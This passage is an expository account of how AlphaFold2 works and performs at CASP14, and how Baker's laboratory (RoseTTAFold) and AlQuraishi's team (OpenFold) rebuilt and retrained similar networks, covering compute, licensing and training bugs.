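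ORF8 also needed some human help. The first predictions had low confidence scores, so the team added five sequences from another database and tried an experimental version of the network that produces several alternative structures. The team's best model scored a GDT_TS of 87. Outeiral (2020) reports in *CASP14* that the models from Baker's and Zhang's groups both got the protein's core wrong. AlphaFold2 got the core right but seemed to have misplaced a loop of about 30 amino acids, until a second experimental structure showed the loop much as predicted.

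### The frame-aligned error

End-to-end training needs a single number for how wrong a structure is. DeepMind devised a new measure for this, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). The calculation lays one amino acid's predicted frame exactly over its true frame and measures how far every atom in the protein then is from its true position. It caps each distance at a maximum value, repeats the process for every frame, and averages the results.

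Jumper and colleagues write a frame T as a rotation R and a shift t, with T∘x = Rx + t. The inverse, T⁻¹∘x, is then the position of atom x as seen from that frame. With F frames and A atoms, asterisks for the true structure and c for the cap, the error is, apart from a constant factor,

FAPE = (1 / FA) Σₖ Σᵢ min(c, ‖Tₖ⁻¹∘xᵢ − Tₖ*⁻¹∘xᵢ*‖)

If a model has every alpha carbon in the right place but one amino acid turned by 90 degrees, its RMSD over alpha carbons is zero. An atom that lies 5 Å straight ahead of that amino acid in the true structure appears 5 Å to the side in the model, so the error for this frame and atom is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 Å. FAPE thus puts heavy weight on which way each amino acid faces, and the side chains depend on that. FAPE also distinguishes a structure from its mirror image. The cap stops a badly placed tail from dominating the total.

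The network also trains on several secondary tasks, such as predicting a distogram.

### Learning from sequences without structures

The PDB is small for machine learning, and DeepMind found two ways to learn from the far larger number of known sequences. One was masked-alignment training, in which the program hides or alters random letters in the alignment and the network has to restore them. It can do this well only if it learns how positions vary together and how the organisms are related. The technique comes from BERT, a Google language model. AlQuraishi notes that Facebook's researchers published a similar network, the MSA Transformer, and probably developed it at the same time. If so, they invented it independently, though at another large technology company.

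The second technique is self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues trained a first network and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, most of which had no experimental structure. They kept the high-confidence predictions, then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The new network could learn from the predictions because it was given only fragments of the proteins and thinned-out alignments, so it had to predict the same structures from less information. The method came from image recognition, where Google researchers had published it as "noisy student" training. AlphaFold2 can reach high accuracy without self-distillation, but Jumper and colleagues report that it improves accuracy considerably.

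### Results at CASP14

AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, count 87 of 92 domains above 70 and 58 above 90, using the best of five attempts at each. The two DeepMind papers give these comparisons with the next best group:

| Measure | AlphaFold2 | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
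| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Sum of z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |

The two error figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein. AlQuraishi puts AlphaFold2's median backbone error at 1.6 Å when the whole protein is counted.

By AlQuraishi's count, AlphaFold2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher than AlphaFold2. AlQuraishi counted only 93 predictions from AlphaFold2, so part of the difference between the two counts may be targets it didn't attempt.

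AlphaFold2's results were so good that some people at CASP suspected fraud. Lupas and colleagues recall a meeting in August 2020, before the organisers had revealed who the entrants were, at which the assessor Nick Grishin concluded that the group behind the results was either close to solving the folding problem or cheating. Lupas's laboratory responded by entering the receptor whose structure it had failed to solve for almost a decade. The structure could not have been leaked because nobody knew it. AlphaFold2's model scored about 80 and the next best about 55. Outeiral describes a similar case in which Henning Tidow's laboratory, after about two years of work on a bacterial membrane protein, solved its structure within hours of getting AlphaFold2's models.

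DeepMind entered the category that allows human intervention. The team made substantial manual changes to three predictions, which raised the average GDT_TS over all domains by 1.14 points. One of the three was for an RNA polymerase of 2,180 amino acids. The network had trained on fragments of 256 amino acids, and parts of its prediction for the longer chain collapsed. The team first worked around this by predicting several sections separately and supplying them as templates. During the competition it then trained the network further on fragments of 384, which fixed the problem. When run on every target without manual intervention, the improved system came within 0.01 points of the submitted predictions, so human judgement accounts for almost none of DeepMind's lead.

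Some of the lowest scores are weak evidence about the method's accuracy. For one target, T1029, other researchers reanalysed the experimental data and got a structure that matched AlphaFold2's model with a GDT_TS of 89. AlphaFold2 did fail on a subunit of a large bacterial ring, scoring about 50. The subunit's shape depends on contacts with its neighbours, and AlphaFold2 predicted each chain alone.

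AlphaFold2 was also accurate outside the competition. On 3,144 newer PDB chains without close templates, its median backbone error was 1.46 Å, again leaving out the worst 5%. Later entrants had little room to improve. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), the overview of the 2024 round, reports a small gain for single proteins between 2020 and 2022 and almost none after that.

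The rest of the field had also improved since 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the automatic servers in CASP14 performed about as well as the best groups in CASP13, including the first AlphaFold.

### Removing parts of the system

Jumper and colleagues retrained AlphaFold2 with various parts missing and compared each version with a baseline that did not use self-distillation. They tested the models on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 recent PDB chains with few usable templates.

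Removing either the templates or invariant point attention made little difference. Without invariant point attention, the network predicts each amino acid's position and orientation directly from the target's own row of the alignment table and does no processing in three dimensions. AlQuraishi was shocked that this worked, since many researchers had expected the three-dimensional attention to be central to the system.

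AlphaFold2 worked without invariant point attention only because recycling was still there. When both were removed, accuracy fell further than in any other test. Both parts refine a rough structure, and either can do much of this refinement without the other. AlQuraishi adds that removing recycling alone also had almost no effect, but a reader of his post objected that the published scores drop noticeably, and Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy. The better reading is that recycling matters more than invariant point attention and partly makes up for its absence.

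The next most harmful change was to stop training the Evoformer on the final structure's error, so that it learned only from secondary tasks such as the distogram. Replacing the triangle updates with ordinary attention also reduced accuracy. Dropping the masked-alignment task did too, particularly for proteins with few relatives.

AlphaFold2's result depends on several ideas, whereas the first AlphaFold depended almost entirely on its predicted distances. AlQuraishi thinks AlphaFold2 contains enough new ideas for six or seven solid machine-learning papers.

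These tests are an imperfect guide to what a rival would have needed. One part can compensate for the loss of another, as recycling does for invariant point attention, so removing parts one at a time understates their combined effect. The tests also can't show which ideas were hardest to find. But they suggest that a team rebuilding the system could miss one part, or get it wrong, and still keep much of the accuracy.

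### What the training took

DeepMind trained the network on 128 TPUv3 cores, processors that Google designs for neural networks. The first stage took about a week, and the second, which used longer protein fragments, took about four days. The total was roughly 1,400 core-days, about nine times the GPU-days used for the first AlphaFold, though a TPU core and a GPU are not equivalent.

This is the compute for one training run, and the finished system needed more. It used five trained models and picked the prediction with the highest confidence. Self-distillation also required an earlier network to predict the 355,993 extra structures. The released code takes about a minute on one GPU to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. If that length is typical, those predictions would take about 250 GPU-days, plus the time to search for alignments.

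The method paper has 34 authors, all affiliated only with DeepMind except Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University. It credits 19 of the 34 with equal contributions. The CASP14 paper thanks 19 more people for their contributions and others for help with datasets and project management. An author list is only a rough guide to a team's size because it doesn't show how long each person worked on the project, and DeepMind has not published the number of person-years.

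The 11 days of training covered only the final network, whose structure the team had already settled. DeepMind must have trained and discarded many others before that, but it has never reported how many there were, how large they were or how much computing they used. Few details of this earlier work have come out. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper before publication, read a draft describing a way of training on two separate pieces of a protein joined together. The final version left it out because the CASP14 system hadn't used it. The CASP14 system did run the main part of the network repeatedly on different samples of the alignment, which made predictions about eight times slower, and the team later found that this added almost nothing.

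The paper and its long supplement were far more informative than Jumper's talk at CASP14. The code and weights released with them let anyone make predictions, but not train a new network. Without the missing figures, it is hard to judge whether computing power or engineering skill did more to produce the design.

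## RoseTTAFold, rebuilt from a conference talk

After CASP14, DeepMind did not indicate when other scientists could use AlphaFold2, and some worried that a private company would keep the program to itself. David Baker's laboratory, whose entry had come second, began building a similar program from what DeepMind had revealed at the conference. Six people, led by postdoctoral researcher Minkyung Baek, developed the network, called RoseTTAFold. They posted a preprint on 15 June 2021, about six and a half months after DeepMind's talk.

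### What the talk gave away

DeepMind's presentation lasted about 30 minutes. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five advances that DeepMind described there:

1. The network starts from the alignment itself, not from coevolution scores that another program has already extracted.
2. Attention replaces convolution, in which each layer combines information only from nearby cells of the grid. Attention can connect positions that are far apart in the sequence in one step.
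3. The network has two tracks, one for the alignment and one for the table of pairs, and they repeatedly exchange information.
4. An SE(3)-equivariant transformer refines the atomic coordinates. "SE(3)-equivariant" means that rotating or shifting the input structure rotates or shifts the output in the same way, so the network doesn't have to learn every orientation separately.
5. DeepMind trained the whole network end to end.

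The list doesn't explain how the two tracks exchange information, which the group had to work out by trial and error. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues complained in their preprint, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network* (2021), that DeepMind had provided "no implementation details". The list also omits several parts of AlphaFold2 that DeepMind's paper later described, including the triangle updates, the frame-aligned error, recycling and self-distillation.

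The fourth item pointed other groups towards a more complicated tool than the one DeepMind had used. Outeiral notes in *AlphaFold 2 is here* that DeepMind's invariant point attention is much simpler than the SE(3)-equivariant transformer, which RoseTTAFold used and most other groups had also been trying.

### From two tracks to three

The group compared at least a dozen network designs. One measure was contact accuracy, which for a protein of L amino acids is the share of the network's L most confident long-range contact predictions that are correct. The paper's supplement gives the gain from several changes, each measured against an otherwise similar network.

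| Change | Gain in contact accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reading the alignment itself instead of ready-made coevolution scores | 2 percentage points |
| Using attention instead of convolution on the pair table | 2 points |
| Using the pair table directly as attention weights for the alignment, instead of a more general form of attention between the two | 4 points |
| Sharing attention weights across all the sequences in an alignment | 2 points |

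DeepMind's talk had supplied the first two ideas. The largest gain came from choosing the better of two ways for the pair table to influence the alignment, a choice the talk had left open. Attention also improved the predicted distances and orientations much more than the small gain in contacts suggests.

Published work filled many of the other gaps. To update the pair table from the alignment, the group borrowed a step from CopulaNet, a program that learns coevolution directly from alignments. AlphaFold2 uses essentially the same step, so here the group found DeepMind's solution in the open literature. The shared attention weights came from Facebook's MSA Transformer, and Google's Performer design reduced the memory that attention needs. The SE(3)-Transformer was already public.

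The resulting two-track network was considerably more accurate than trRosetta. Baek and colleagues then added a third track, which holds the coordinates of the protein's backbone. A three-track block works as follows:

1. Attention updates the alignment track, which in turn updates the pair track.
2. Attention refines the pair track, and the result feeds back into the alignment.
3. The SE(3)-Transformer uses both tracks to shift each amino acid's backbone atoms. It considers only the nearest 64 or 128 amino acids.
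4. The new structure updates the alignment through four sets of attention weights, which connect only amino acids within 8, 12, 16 and 20 Å of each other.

The network was clearly less accurate when it moved the atoms before the other two tracks had exchanged information. The final version has eight two-track blocks followed by five three-track blocks, with 130 million parameters in total.

To test whether the third track was responsible for the improvement, Baek and colleagues compared two-track and three-track networks with the same training data and similar attention mechanisms. The three-track networks did better, including against a two-track network with SE(3) layers added at the end, which was the group's closest imitation of the design in DeepMind's talk.

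AlphaFold2 was more accurate than RoseTTAFold without a third track, so the track can't be essential. It may have served part of the same purpose as recycling, which also lets a rough structure influence how the network interprets the alignment. Baek and colleagues came close to discovering recycling too. They tried feeding finished predictions back into the network as templates, and some of the new models were better, but they couldn't reliably identify those models from the accuracy estimates. DeepMind had trained its network with recycling, whereas Baek and colleagues tried the feedback only after training theirs.

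### Fitting the network into memory

Training RoseTTAFold took about four weeks on eight Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each. That is roughly 224 GPU-days, five times as many as trRosetta needed. AlphaFold2's training took about six times as many core-days as RoseTTAFold's, though on a different kind of processor. RoseTTAFold's training set contained 208,659 protein chains that were in the PDB by February 2020, before CASP14 began.

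Memory was the tightest limit. Doubling a protein's length makes the pair table four times as large. During training the group therefore cut every protein down to at most 260 amino acids. Each crop consisted of two separate segments, which could come from anywhere in the chain, so that the network could learn about pairs too far apart to fit in a single stretch, such as positions 10 and 500.

RoseTTAFold also predicts long proteins in pieces, or crops, each made of two segments of 150 amino acids. The full pair table for a protein of 600 amino acids has 360,000 cells, while the table for one crop has only 90,000. The protein divides into four segments, which can be paired in six ways, so covering every pair takes at least six crops. The program runs many overlapping crops and averages the results, giving more weight to those predicted with higher confidence.

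This workaround was more accurate than predicting the whole protein at once. Memory limited RoseTTAFold to the top 1,000 sequences of an alignment, and Baek and colleagues suspected that working in pieces let it use the most relevant sequences for each region.

The program can turn the averaged predictions into a structure in two ways.

| | PyRosetta version | End-to-end version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rosetta folds the chain to fit the predicted distances and orientations | A final set of SE(3) layers produces coordinates directly |
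| Output | All atoms | Backbone only |
| Typical time | 5 minutes on a GPU, then an hour on 15 processor cores | About 10 minutes on a GPU, for proteins under 400 amino acids |
| GPU memory for longer proteins | 8 gigabytes | 24 gigabytes |

Both versions of RoseTTAFold first take about an hour and a half to search for related sequences and templates. The Institute for Protein Design (2021) advertised a structure in as little as ten minutes on a gaming computer, but that time excludes the search.

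The PyRosetta version was more accurate than the end-to-end version, even though it kept the separate folding step that DeepMind had abandoned. Baek and colleagues blamed the end-to-end version's weaker results on memory limits during training and its lack of side chains, and they expected it to catch up eventually. In June 2021, though, an academic group could get most of the benefit of DeepMind's ideas without making end-to-end prediction work well.

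### Accuracy on CASP14 and CAMEO targets

On the CASP14 targets, RoseTTAFold clearly beat Zhang's server and both of the laboratory's own competition entries, which used trRosetta, but it remained behind AlphaFold2. The paper shows the average TM-scores only in a chart, but it reports that models with a predicted lDDT above 0.8 had an average error of 2.6 Å over the alpha carbons. AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold2's median error was 1.6 Å across all its targets, including those predicted with less confidence. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that RoseTTAFold was well short of AlphaFold2's accuracy.

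RoseTTAFold also depended less than trRosetta on having a large alignment, as AlphaFold2 did.

The CASP14 structures were already public when the group ran this test, but CAMEO provided a blind one. RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO's weekly rounds on 15 May 2021, and by 19 June it had predicted 69 targets of medium or high difficulty, outperforming every other server in the test. The paper names four rivals, including the laboratory's older server, Robetta, but not AlphaFold2 or Zhang's server. The result therefore confirms the advance over trRosetta but doesn't show how close RoseTTAFold came to AlphaFold2.

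At the CASP15 conference, Baek (2022), in *Protein structure prediction*, asked on one slide whether academia could make something like AlphaFold and answered on the next, "Academia can do!" The results support that answer for a laboratory that already knew the outline of DeepMind's design.

### Crystals that trRosetta couldn't solve

The group also tested whether its models were good enough to help experimenters. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters the beam in each direction, but not the phases of the scattered waves, and a crystallographer needs both to work out the structure. In molecular replacement, a computer places an approximate model of the protein in the crystal and calculates rough phases from it. This often fails unless the model is quite accurate.

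Baek and colleagues took four sets of crystal data that earlier attempts had failed to solve using structures from the PDB. RoseTTAFold's models led to solutions for all four, while trRosetta's models led to none.

- **GLYAT, an enzyme from cattle:** The placement program gives each position of the model a score. A score of 60 or more is almost always right, and one below 30 is probably wrong. Models from known relatives scored at most 11 even in the correct position. The five RoseTTAFold models scored between 88 and 148, and between 117 and 188 once the program gave less weight to the parts that RoseTTAFold was unsure of.
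- **A bacterial oxidoreductase:** The first search placed five copies of the protein correctly and a sixth wrongly. The researchers noticed two plausible pairs among the copies and searched again with one of them, which gave a clear solution.
- **A bacterial surface protein:** The only related structure covered 38% of the sequence. Models of the whole protein clashed with each other in the crystal, but the search worked after the researchers split them into two domains. Models from five other programs, including RaptorX, I-TASSER and QUARK, all failed.
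- **Lrbp, a protein from a fungus:** Other attempts had failed over four years, and so did RoseTTAFold's standard models. The researchers then built more varied models from eight different alignments and cut away the parts with a high estimated error.

Three of these solutions took some expert judgement, so a biologist with a prediction from the web server might not have got as far. But the comparison with trRosetta is strong evidence of progress, because even the experts could succeed only if the models were accurate enough.

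### Predicting complexes

Most proteins work by binding to others, but AlphaFold2 at CASP14 predicted each chain alone. Because of its memory limits, RoseTTAFold had learned to handle two segments with a gap between them, and Baek and colleagues realised that the segments could come from different proteins. The usual method was to predict each protein separately and then fit the rigid shapes together. RoseTTAFold instead predicts the chains together in about 30 minutes, so each chain's predicted shape can adjust to the others.

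The group tested this on bacterial complexes of two or three chains with known structures. Many predictions had a TM-score above 0.8, and four examples in Baek's talk scored between 0.89 and 0.95. The network had been trained only on single chains, so it can't have memorised how these complexes fit together, though some of the individual chains may have been in its training data.

A smaller two-track version of RoseTTAFold later sped up a search for interacting proteins in yeast. It took about 10 seconds on a complex of 1,000 amino acids, while AlphaFold took about 1,800 seconds. The search covered 4.3 million pairs. If every pair had been that size, one processor would have needed about 245 years to check them all with AlphaFold, compared with 16 months with the smaller RoseTTAFold. The researchers therefore used RoseTTAFold to narrow the list to 5,495 pairs and ran AlphaFold on those, which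 left 1,505 that probably interact.

### Why AlphaFold2 was still ahead

In the preprint, Baek and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the remaining gap. Their hardware had limited the size of the networks they could try, and DeepMind had used more computing power for each prediction. In the version *Science* published in July, they added a third, that a different architecture or training objective might have done better.

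Later evidence has undermined the explanation about computing power per prediction. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single protein, but its released code can predict the structure of a protein of moderate length in about a minute. The repeated runs that slowed its CASP14 predictions had added almost nothing to their accuracy.

Hardware is a more plausible reason. In the group's tests, a larger network was more accurate than a smaller one, and memory limited the length of the crops and the number of sequences. The 260-amino-acid crop limit probably wasn't decisive by itself, since AlphaFold2 was trained mostly on crops of 256.

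The best evidence for the third explanation is RoseTTAFold2, which closed the gap on single proteins in 2023. Baek described it as still in preparation in December 2022. A user of the message board of Rosetta@home, the laboratory's volunteer computing project, quoted its abstract on 30 May 2023 in *RosettaFold 2 released*. As the software catalogue entry SBGrid's *RoseTTAFold2* summarises, the new version extends the three-track design over the whole network and adopts three things from AlphaFold2:

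- the frame-aligned point error, where the first version had measured errors in coordinates by RMSD
- recycling during training
- a distillation set, meaning extra training examples that AlphaFold2 had predicted

None of the three appears in the group's list of what it learned from the talk. They came from DeepMind's paper and, for the distillation set, from the output of DeepMind's trained network. The diagram in Baek's talk shows that RoseTTAFold2 kept the SE(3)-Transformer, so it didn't need to copy invariant point attention. RoseTTAFold2 changed several things at once, so its success doesn't show how much each change contributed.

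A rough outline was therefore enough for Baker's laboratory to get well past trRosetta in about half a year. The laboratory didn't match AlphaFold2 until two and a half years after the talk, and it had DeepMind's full method and AlphaFold2's predictions to learn from. Because the group spent much of that time on other projects, such as protein design and RNA, the delay doesn't show how long the remaining work required. The later discussion of timing covers how much longer the first system would have taken without the talk.

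### Volunteers working from the same clues

Other people were trying to rebuild AlphaFold2 before July 2021. Georgy Derevyanko led a project called OpenFold 2, separate from the later, better-known OpenFold. Some members of EleutherAI, an online collective that builds open language models, were also working on a version.

Outeiral recalls that when he talked to Derevyanko right after CASP14, Derevyanko had already worked out most of the main elements of the design. When the full paper appeared, Outeiral was disappointed to find no deep new principle of protein folding in it. In his view, the ideas matched what DeepMind had disclosed at the conference, and the success came from engineering and computing power.

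The volunteers' experience partly supports Outeiral. People outside DeepMind could infer the general design within days, but RoseTTAFold was the most accurate program that other scientists could use for the month after its release, so none of the volunteer projects had got as far. But he goes too far in arguing that an academic group with similar ideas could not have put them into practice. Baker's group did much of that on eight GPUs, with donated cloud computing time and expertise from Microsoft. The group also already had a strong folding program and years of experience in the field.

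### What prompted DeepMind to release its code

DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code and weights on 15 July 2021, a month after the RoseTTAFold preprint. The AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold papers both appeared that same day. The timing made it natural to suspect that competition had forced the release, as Outeiral suggested in the first version of *AlphaFold 2 is here*.

He then withdrew the suggestion. A source he calls reputable but doesn't name told him that DeepMind had already promised open code in the manuscript it submitted on 11 May. That was five weeks before the RoseTTAFold preprint and four days before RoseTTAFold's first predictions in CAMEO. If the source is right, neither can have caused the promise.

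The reply relies on one anonymous source, and it doesn't rule out every kind of influence. DeepMind may have known or guessed earlier that academic groups were rebuilding its system. RoseTTAFold's appearance might also have affected the date or the terms of the release, even if DeepMind had already decided to publish the code.

Baker's laboratory wasn't far ahead in openness either. It offered a web server with its June preprint, and researchers submitted over 4,500 proteins in the first month, according to the Institute for Protein Design. The laboratory released the code and weights with the July paper, but licensed the weights only for non-commercial use. The server gave biologists access to much better predictions about a month before they could run AlphaFold2 themselves. There is no good evidence that they would have waited longer for AlphaFold2 without RoseTTAFold.

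## OpenFold, retrained from the published method

Baker's laboratory had to work from an outline, but from July 2021 other scientists had DeepMind's full paper and could test whether it left anything out and how much computing the method needs. In one such attempt, Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University led researchers from other universities and companies in rewriting AlphaFold2 as an open program called OpenFold. They trained it to almost exactly the same accuracy and released it in June 2022.

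### What DeepMind released and what it withheld

In July 2021 DeepMind published its AlphaFold2 method paper (Jumper and colleagues), a supplement with pseudocode for the network, the code for making predictions, and the weights. It also listed the version of every public database it had used. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) points out that DeepMind did not release the training code, or the alignments and other prepared data needed for training.

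AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that DeepMind planned to release the code well before the RoseTTAFold preprint. This agrees with what Outeiral heard from his unnamed source. The two accounts may not be independent, since reviewers were among the few outsiders who could have read the manuscript DeepMind submitted in May.

DeepMind released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the original licence for the weights limited them to non-commercial use, along with any structure predicted in DeepMind's online notebook. Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main* preserves that wording in a copy of DeepMind's files. For about six months, a drug company could therefore study the code but not use the trained network in its business. Google DeepMind's change log, *Releases*, records the switch to CC BY 4.0, which allows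 any use with credit. The weights did not change, and the file that came with the new licence is dated 19 January 2022.

The new licence did not help scientists who wanted to train the network for a different task. That means adjusting the weights on new examples, which requires training code and an alignment for each example. AlQuraishi (2023) says in the abstract of a talk, *OpenFold*, that the missing code and alignments held up two tasks, predicting the alternative shapes a protein can take and predicting antibodies.

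Protein complexes are the clearest case. DeepMind retrained AlphaFold2 on complexes to produce AlphaFold-Multimer, which it described in October 2021 and which became the most accurate program for predicting their structures. Outsiders could only change the input to the original network. Baek had found that if the numbering of the amino acids jumps by a large amount between two proteins, AlphaFold2 treats them as one chain with a long gap and often predicts how they fit together. This method works well, especially for copies of the same protein, but it is less accurate than AlphaFold-Multimer.

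### Rewriting the program

OpenFold uses PyTorch, the most popular software framework for neural networks, while DeepMind used Google's JAX. The team kept the network's arithmetic identical, so each program can load the other's weights. This also allows a strict check, since a correct rewrite must reproduce DeepMind's predictions when it runs DeepMind's weights. According to OpenFold's README, the team followed DeepMind's code where it disagreed with the paper.

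Baek and colleagues had found their design by comparing a dozen networks. The OpenFold team could look up most of AlphaFold2's design, and had to rely on the written description only for the training procedure.

Memory was the main engineering problem. AlphaFold2 has about 93 million parameters, fewer than RoseTTAFold, but a single table of intermediate results can fill 12 gigabytes during training. A first version of OpenFold, modelled closely on DeepMind's code, often crashed when it had allocated as little as 40% of the GPU's memory, because the free space lay in fragments too small to use. The team rewrote the attention steps to overwrite old results in place, which cut the peak memory use of those steps to a fifth of what standard PyTorch code needs. The team also added a training mode for older GPUs such as the V100, which many university laboratories still had.

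These changes let OpenFold predict structures three to four times faster than AlphaFold2 and handle more than 4,000 amino acids on one GPU, while AlphaFold2 crashes beyond about 2,500.

### Sixteen million alignments

The training data took far more work to replace. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team rebuilt it from public databases. They made three alignments for each of the roughly 140,000 distinct protein chains in the PDB, each from different sequence collections. They also needed alignments of proteins without known structures for self-distillation, so they searched every cluster in Uniclust30, a public collection of proteins clustered by sequence similarity, against all the others. This produced about 16 million more alignments.

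Many of those alignments overlapped. The team repeatedly removed the alignment whose main sequence appeared in the most other alignments, until each main sequence appeared only in its own. They then dropped alignments that had fewer than 200 sequences or a main sequence shorter than 200 or longer than 1,024 amino acids, which left 270,262 alignments.

A single thorough search can take several hours, and the whole collection took more than four million hours of computing, or over 450 years on one processor. The Flatiron Institute, a non-profit research institute in New York, supplied the computers. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that needing this much computing had shut all but a few large groups out of the field. DeepMind's decision not to release its alignments withheld no knowledge from other scientists, since the databases and search software were already public, but it meant they had to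 spend computing time making their own. OpenProteinSet is free to download, so later groups don't have to repeat the searches.

The OpenFold team used DeepMind's released weights to predict the 270,262 structures for self-distillation. DeepMind had trained its own first network for this step, but doing the same would have meant paying for another long run. This shortcut matters for interpreting the result because only about a quarter of OpenFold's training examples came from the PDB, and the rest had structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted.

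The 2024 paper describes OpenFold as trained "from scratch", but this applies only to its weights, because its training data depended on AlphaFold2. The experiment therefore shows that the published procedure works for a team that already has AlphaFold2. A team without it could probably have replicated the model too, since Jumper and colleagues found that the network reaches high accuracy even without self-distillation, but the OpenFold experiment didn't test this.

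### The training run

Training had three stages. The first used 10 million samples, each a fragment of up to 256 amino acids. The second used 1.5 million samples of up to 384 amino acids with larger alignments, and added a penalty for physically impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms. The third used another 500,000 samples and trained the network to estimate the TM-score of its own predictions.

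The OpenFold team ran this on 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each. DeepMind had updated its weights after every 128 proteins, one per processor core. The OpenFold team processed one protein per GPU and added up the results of three rounds before each update, so each update used 132 proteins.

The run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 47 days if all 44 GPUs ran continuously. It used over nine times as many GPU-days as RoseTTAFold, on a faster GPU. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $100,000. A well-funded laboratory could afford that once, but when Ahdritz and colleagues found mistakes in their code, they judged a second run too expensive and left the mistakes in the released model.

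### Bugs and gaps in the description

One gap was in how alignments were chosen for self-distillation. DeepMind started from the same database and selected 355,993 alignments. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that they interpreted the first filtering step differently from DeepMind because the AlphaFold2 paper describes it ambiguously.

More strangely, some runs got stuck. In most runs, accuracy shot up to an lDDT of about 0.83 out of 1 after a few thousand updates, but in others it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. Some of the stuck runs suddenly recovered after more than 10,000 updates. Developers outside the team saw the same thing.

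The trouble seems to come from the cap on FAPE, DeepMind's frame-aligned point error. When an atom's error is above the cap, moving the atom slightly closer to its correct position doesn't reduce the loss, and early in training most atoms are that far off. The original method applies the cap to every protein in 90% of batches, so the network can learn little from most early batches. The OpenFold team instead applied it to about 90% of the proteins within each batch. Of five test runs with the old rule, two learned quickly, two learned late and one never did. With the new rule, all 15 runs learned quickly. The team still can't say whether the fault was in its own code or in DeepMind's method.

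The main run also contained two errors:

- During the long first stage, a bug removed the templates from all the self-distillation examples. The finished model is as accurate as AlphaFold2 overall but worse at some tasks that depend on templates, and it seems to ignore a template's amino acid sequence. In shorter runs without the bug, templates worked normally.
- Training programs limit how far one update can move the weights. DeepMind applied this limit to each protein separately, while OpenFold applied it to the whole batch. The developers of Uni-Fold, another retraining project, noticed the difference and found that DeepMind's way is slightly more accurate.

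OpenFold matched AlphaFold2 despite all this. The design works despite mistakes, much as it still worked when DeepMind removed single parts in tests.

### Accuracy compared with AlphaFold2

The team compared the two programs on nearly 200 CAMEO proteins from the three months up to 16 January 2022, and on 90 domains from CASP15, the 2022 round of CASP.

| Test | Measure | OpenFold | AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|---|---|
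| CAMEO | Mean lDDT over alpha carbons | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| CASP15 | Mean GDT_TS | 73.8 | 74.6 |

With only 90 domains, either CASP15 average could easily be off by five points, so the 0.8-point gap between them doesn't show that either model is more accurate. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the domains.

CASP15 is a cleaner test than CAMEO because none of its structures were public by December 2021, the cutoff for the PDB structures in OpenFold's training data. The training data overlaps with the CAMEO period, although Ahdritz and colleagues describe the CAMEO proteins as unseen. The CASP15 comparison wasn't blind, because OpenFold was still training during much of the competition and the team scored it afterwards.

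OpenFold also used newer sequence collections and over three years of structures that weren't in AlphaFold2's training set, which stopped at April 2018. Neither gave it a visible advantage. When the project launched in June 2022, one of its founders claimed in an OpenFold press release that the model was more accurate on average than AlphaFold2, but the published figures don't support this.

### Most of the accuracy comes early

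With working training code, the team could track how the network's accuracy improved during training. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours (about a day and a half on 44 GPUs), which was 3% of the training total. It reached 95% in 2,500 GPU-hours, or about two and a half days.

The random starting weights had little effect on accuracy. Ahdritz and colleagues trained 15 networks from different starting weights for 10,000 updates each, and all of them scored between 0.848 and 0.881 on the CAMEO proteins.

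The remaining 97% of the computing makes finer improvements. The second stage hardly improves accuracy, even for proteins of more than 500 amino acids, but it quickly removes chemically impossible features from the predicted structures. Other researchers had found that AlphaFold2 can pick out the best of several candidate structures for a protein, as if it had learned something about the energy of folding. OpenFold develops this ability slowly, long after its accuracy has levelled off.

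These figures weaken the idea that universities lacked the computers to train such a network. The eight GPUs that trained RoseTTAFold could supply 1,500 GPU-hours in eight days, though they were an older and slower model. Finding the design would take far more computing, since testing a hundred candidates to the same point would use 150,000 GPU-hours, three times as much as OpenFold's whole run. FastFold, a community project that builds on OpenFold, has since made training faster, but nobody had such software while DeepMind was developing AlphaFold2.

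### The order in which the network learns

The early predictions look like flattened versions of the later ones. The atoms first spread out roughly along a line, then across a plane, and finally in three dimensions.

OpenFold's predictions also became accurate for short fragments before whole proteins. The team cut the test proteins into fragments and scored each one separately. After 1,000 updates, fragments of ten amino acids had an average GDT_TS above 50, while whole proteins scored below 10. From about 1,800 updates all the scores rose quickly, and by 3,000 the short fragments scored about 90 and the whole proteins about 70. In the finished network, the gap between them is only ten points.

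Protein chains fold locally into two common patterns, spiral helices and flat sheets of strands lying side by side. OpenFold learns helices first, then sheets, then rarer patterns, roughly in order of how common they are. It learns short helices and narrow sheets before long helices and wide sheets. Most helices appear whole between one check during training and the next, instead of growing piece by piece.

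The network gets the overall fold nearly right a few hundred updates before its sheets become recognisable, which seems to contradict the results for fragments. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest this is because the program they used to identify helices and sheets relies on precise hydrogen bonds. The network may produce the right general shape well before it places the atoms precisely enough for the program to detect sheets.

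None of this says how real proteins fold. It describes how the network's predictions improve as its weights change.

### Training on fewer structures

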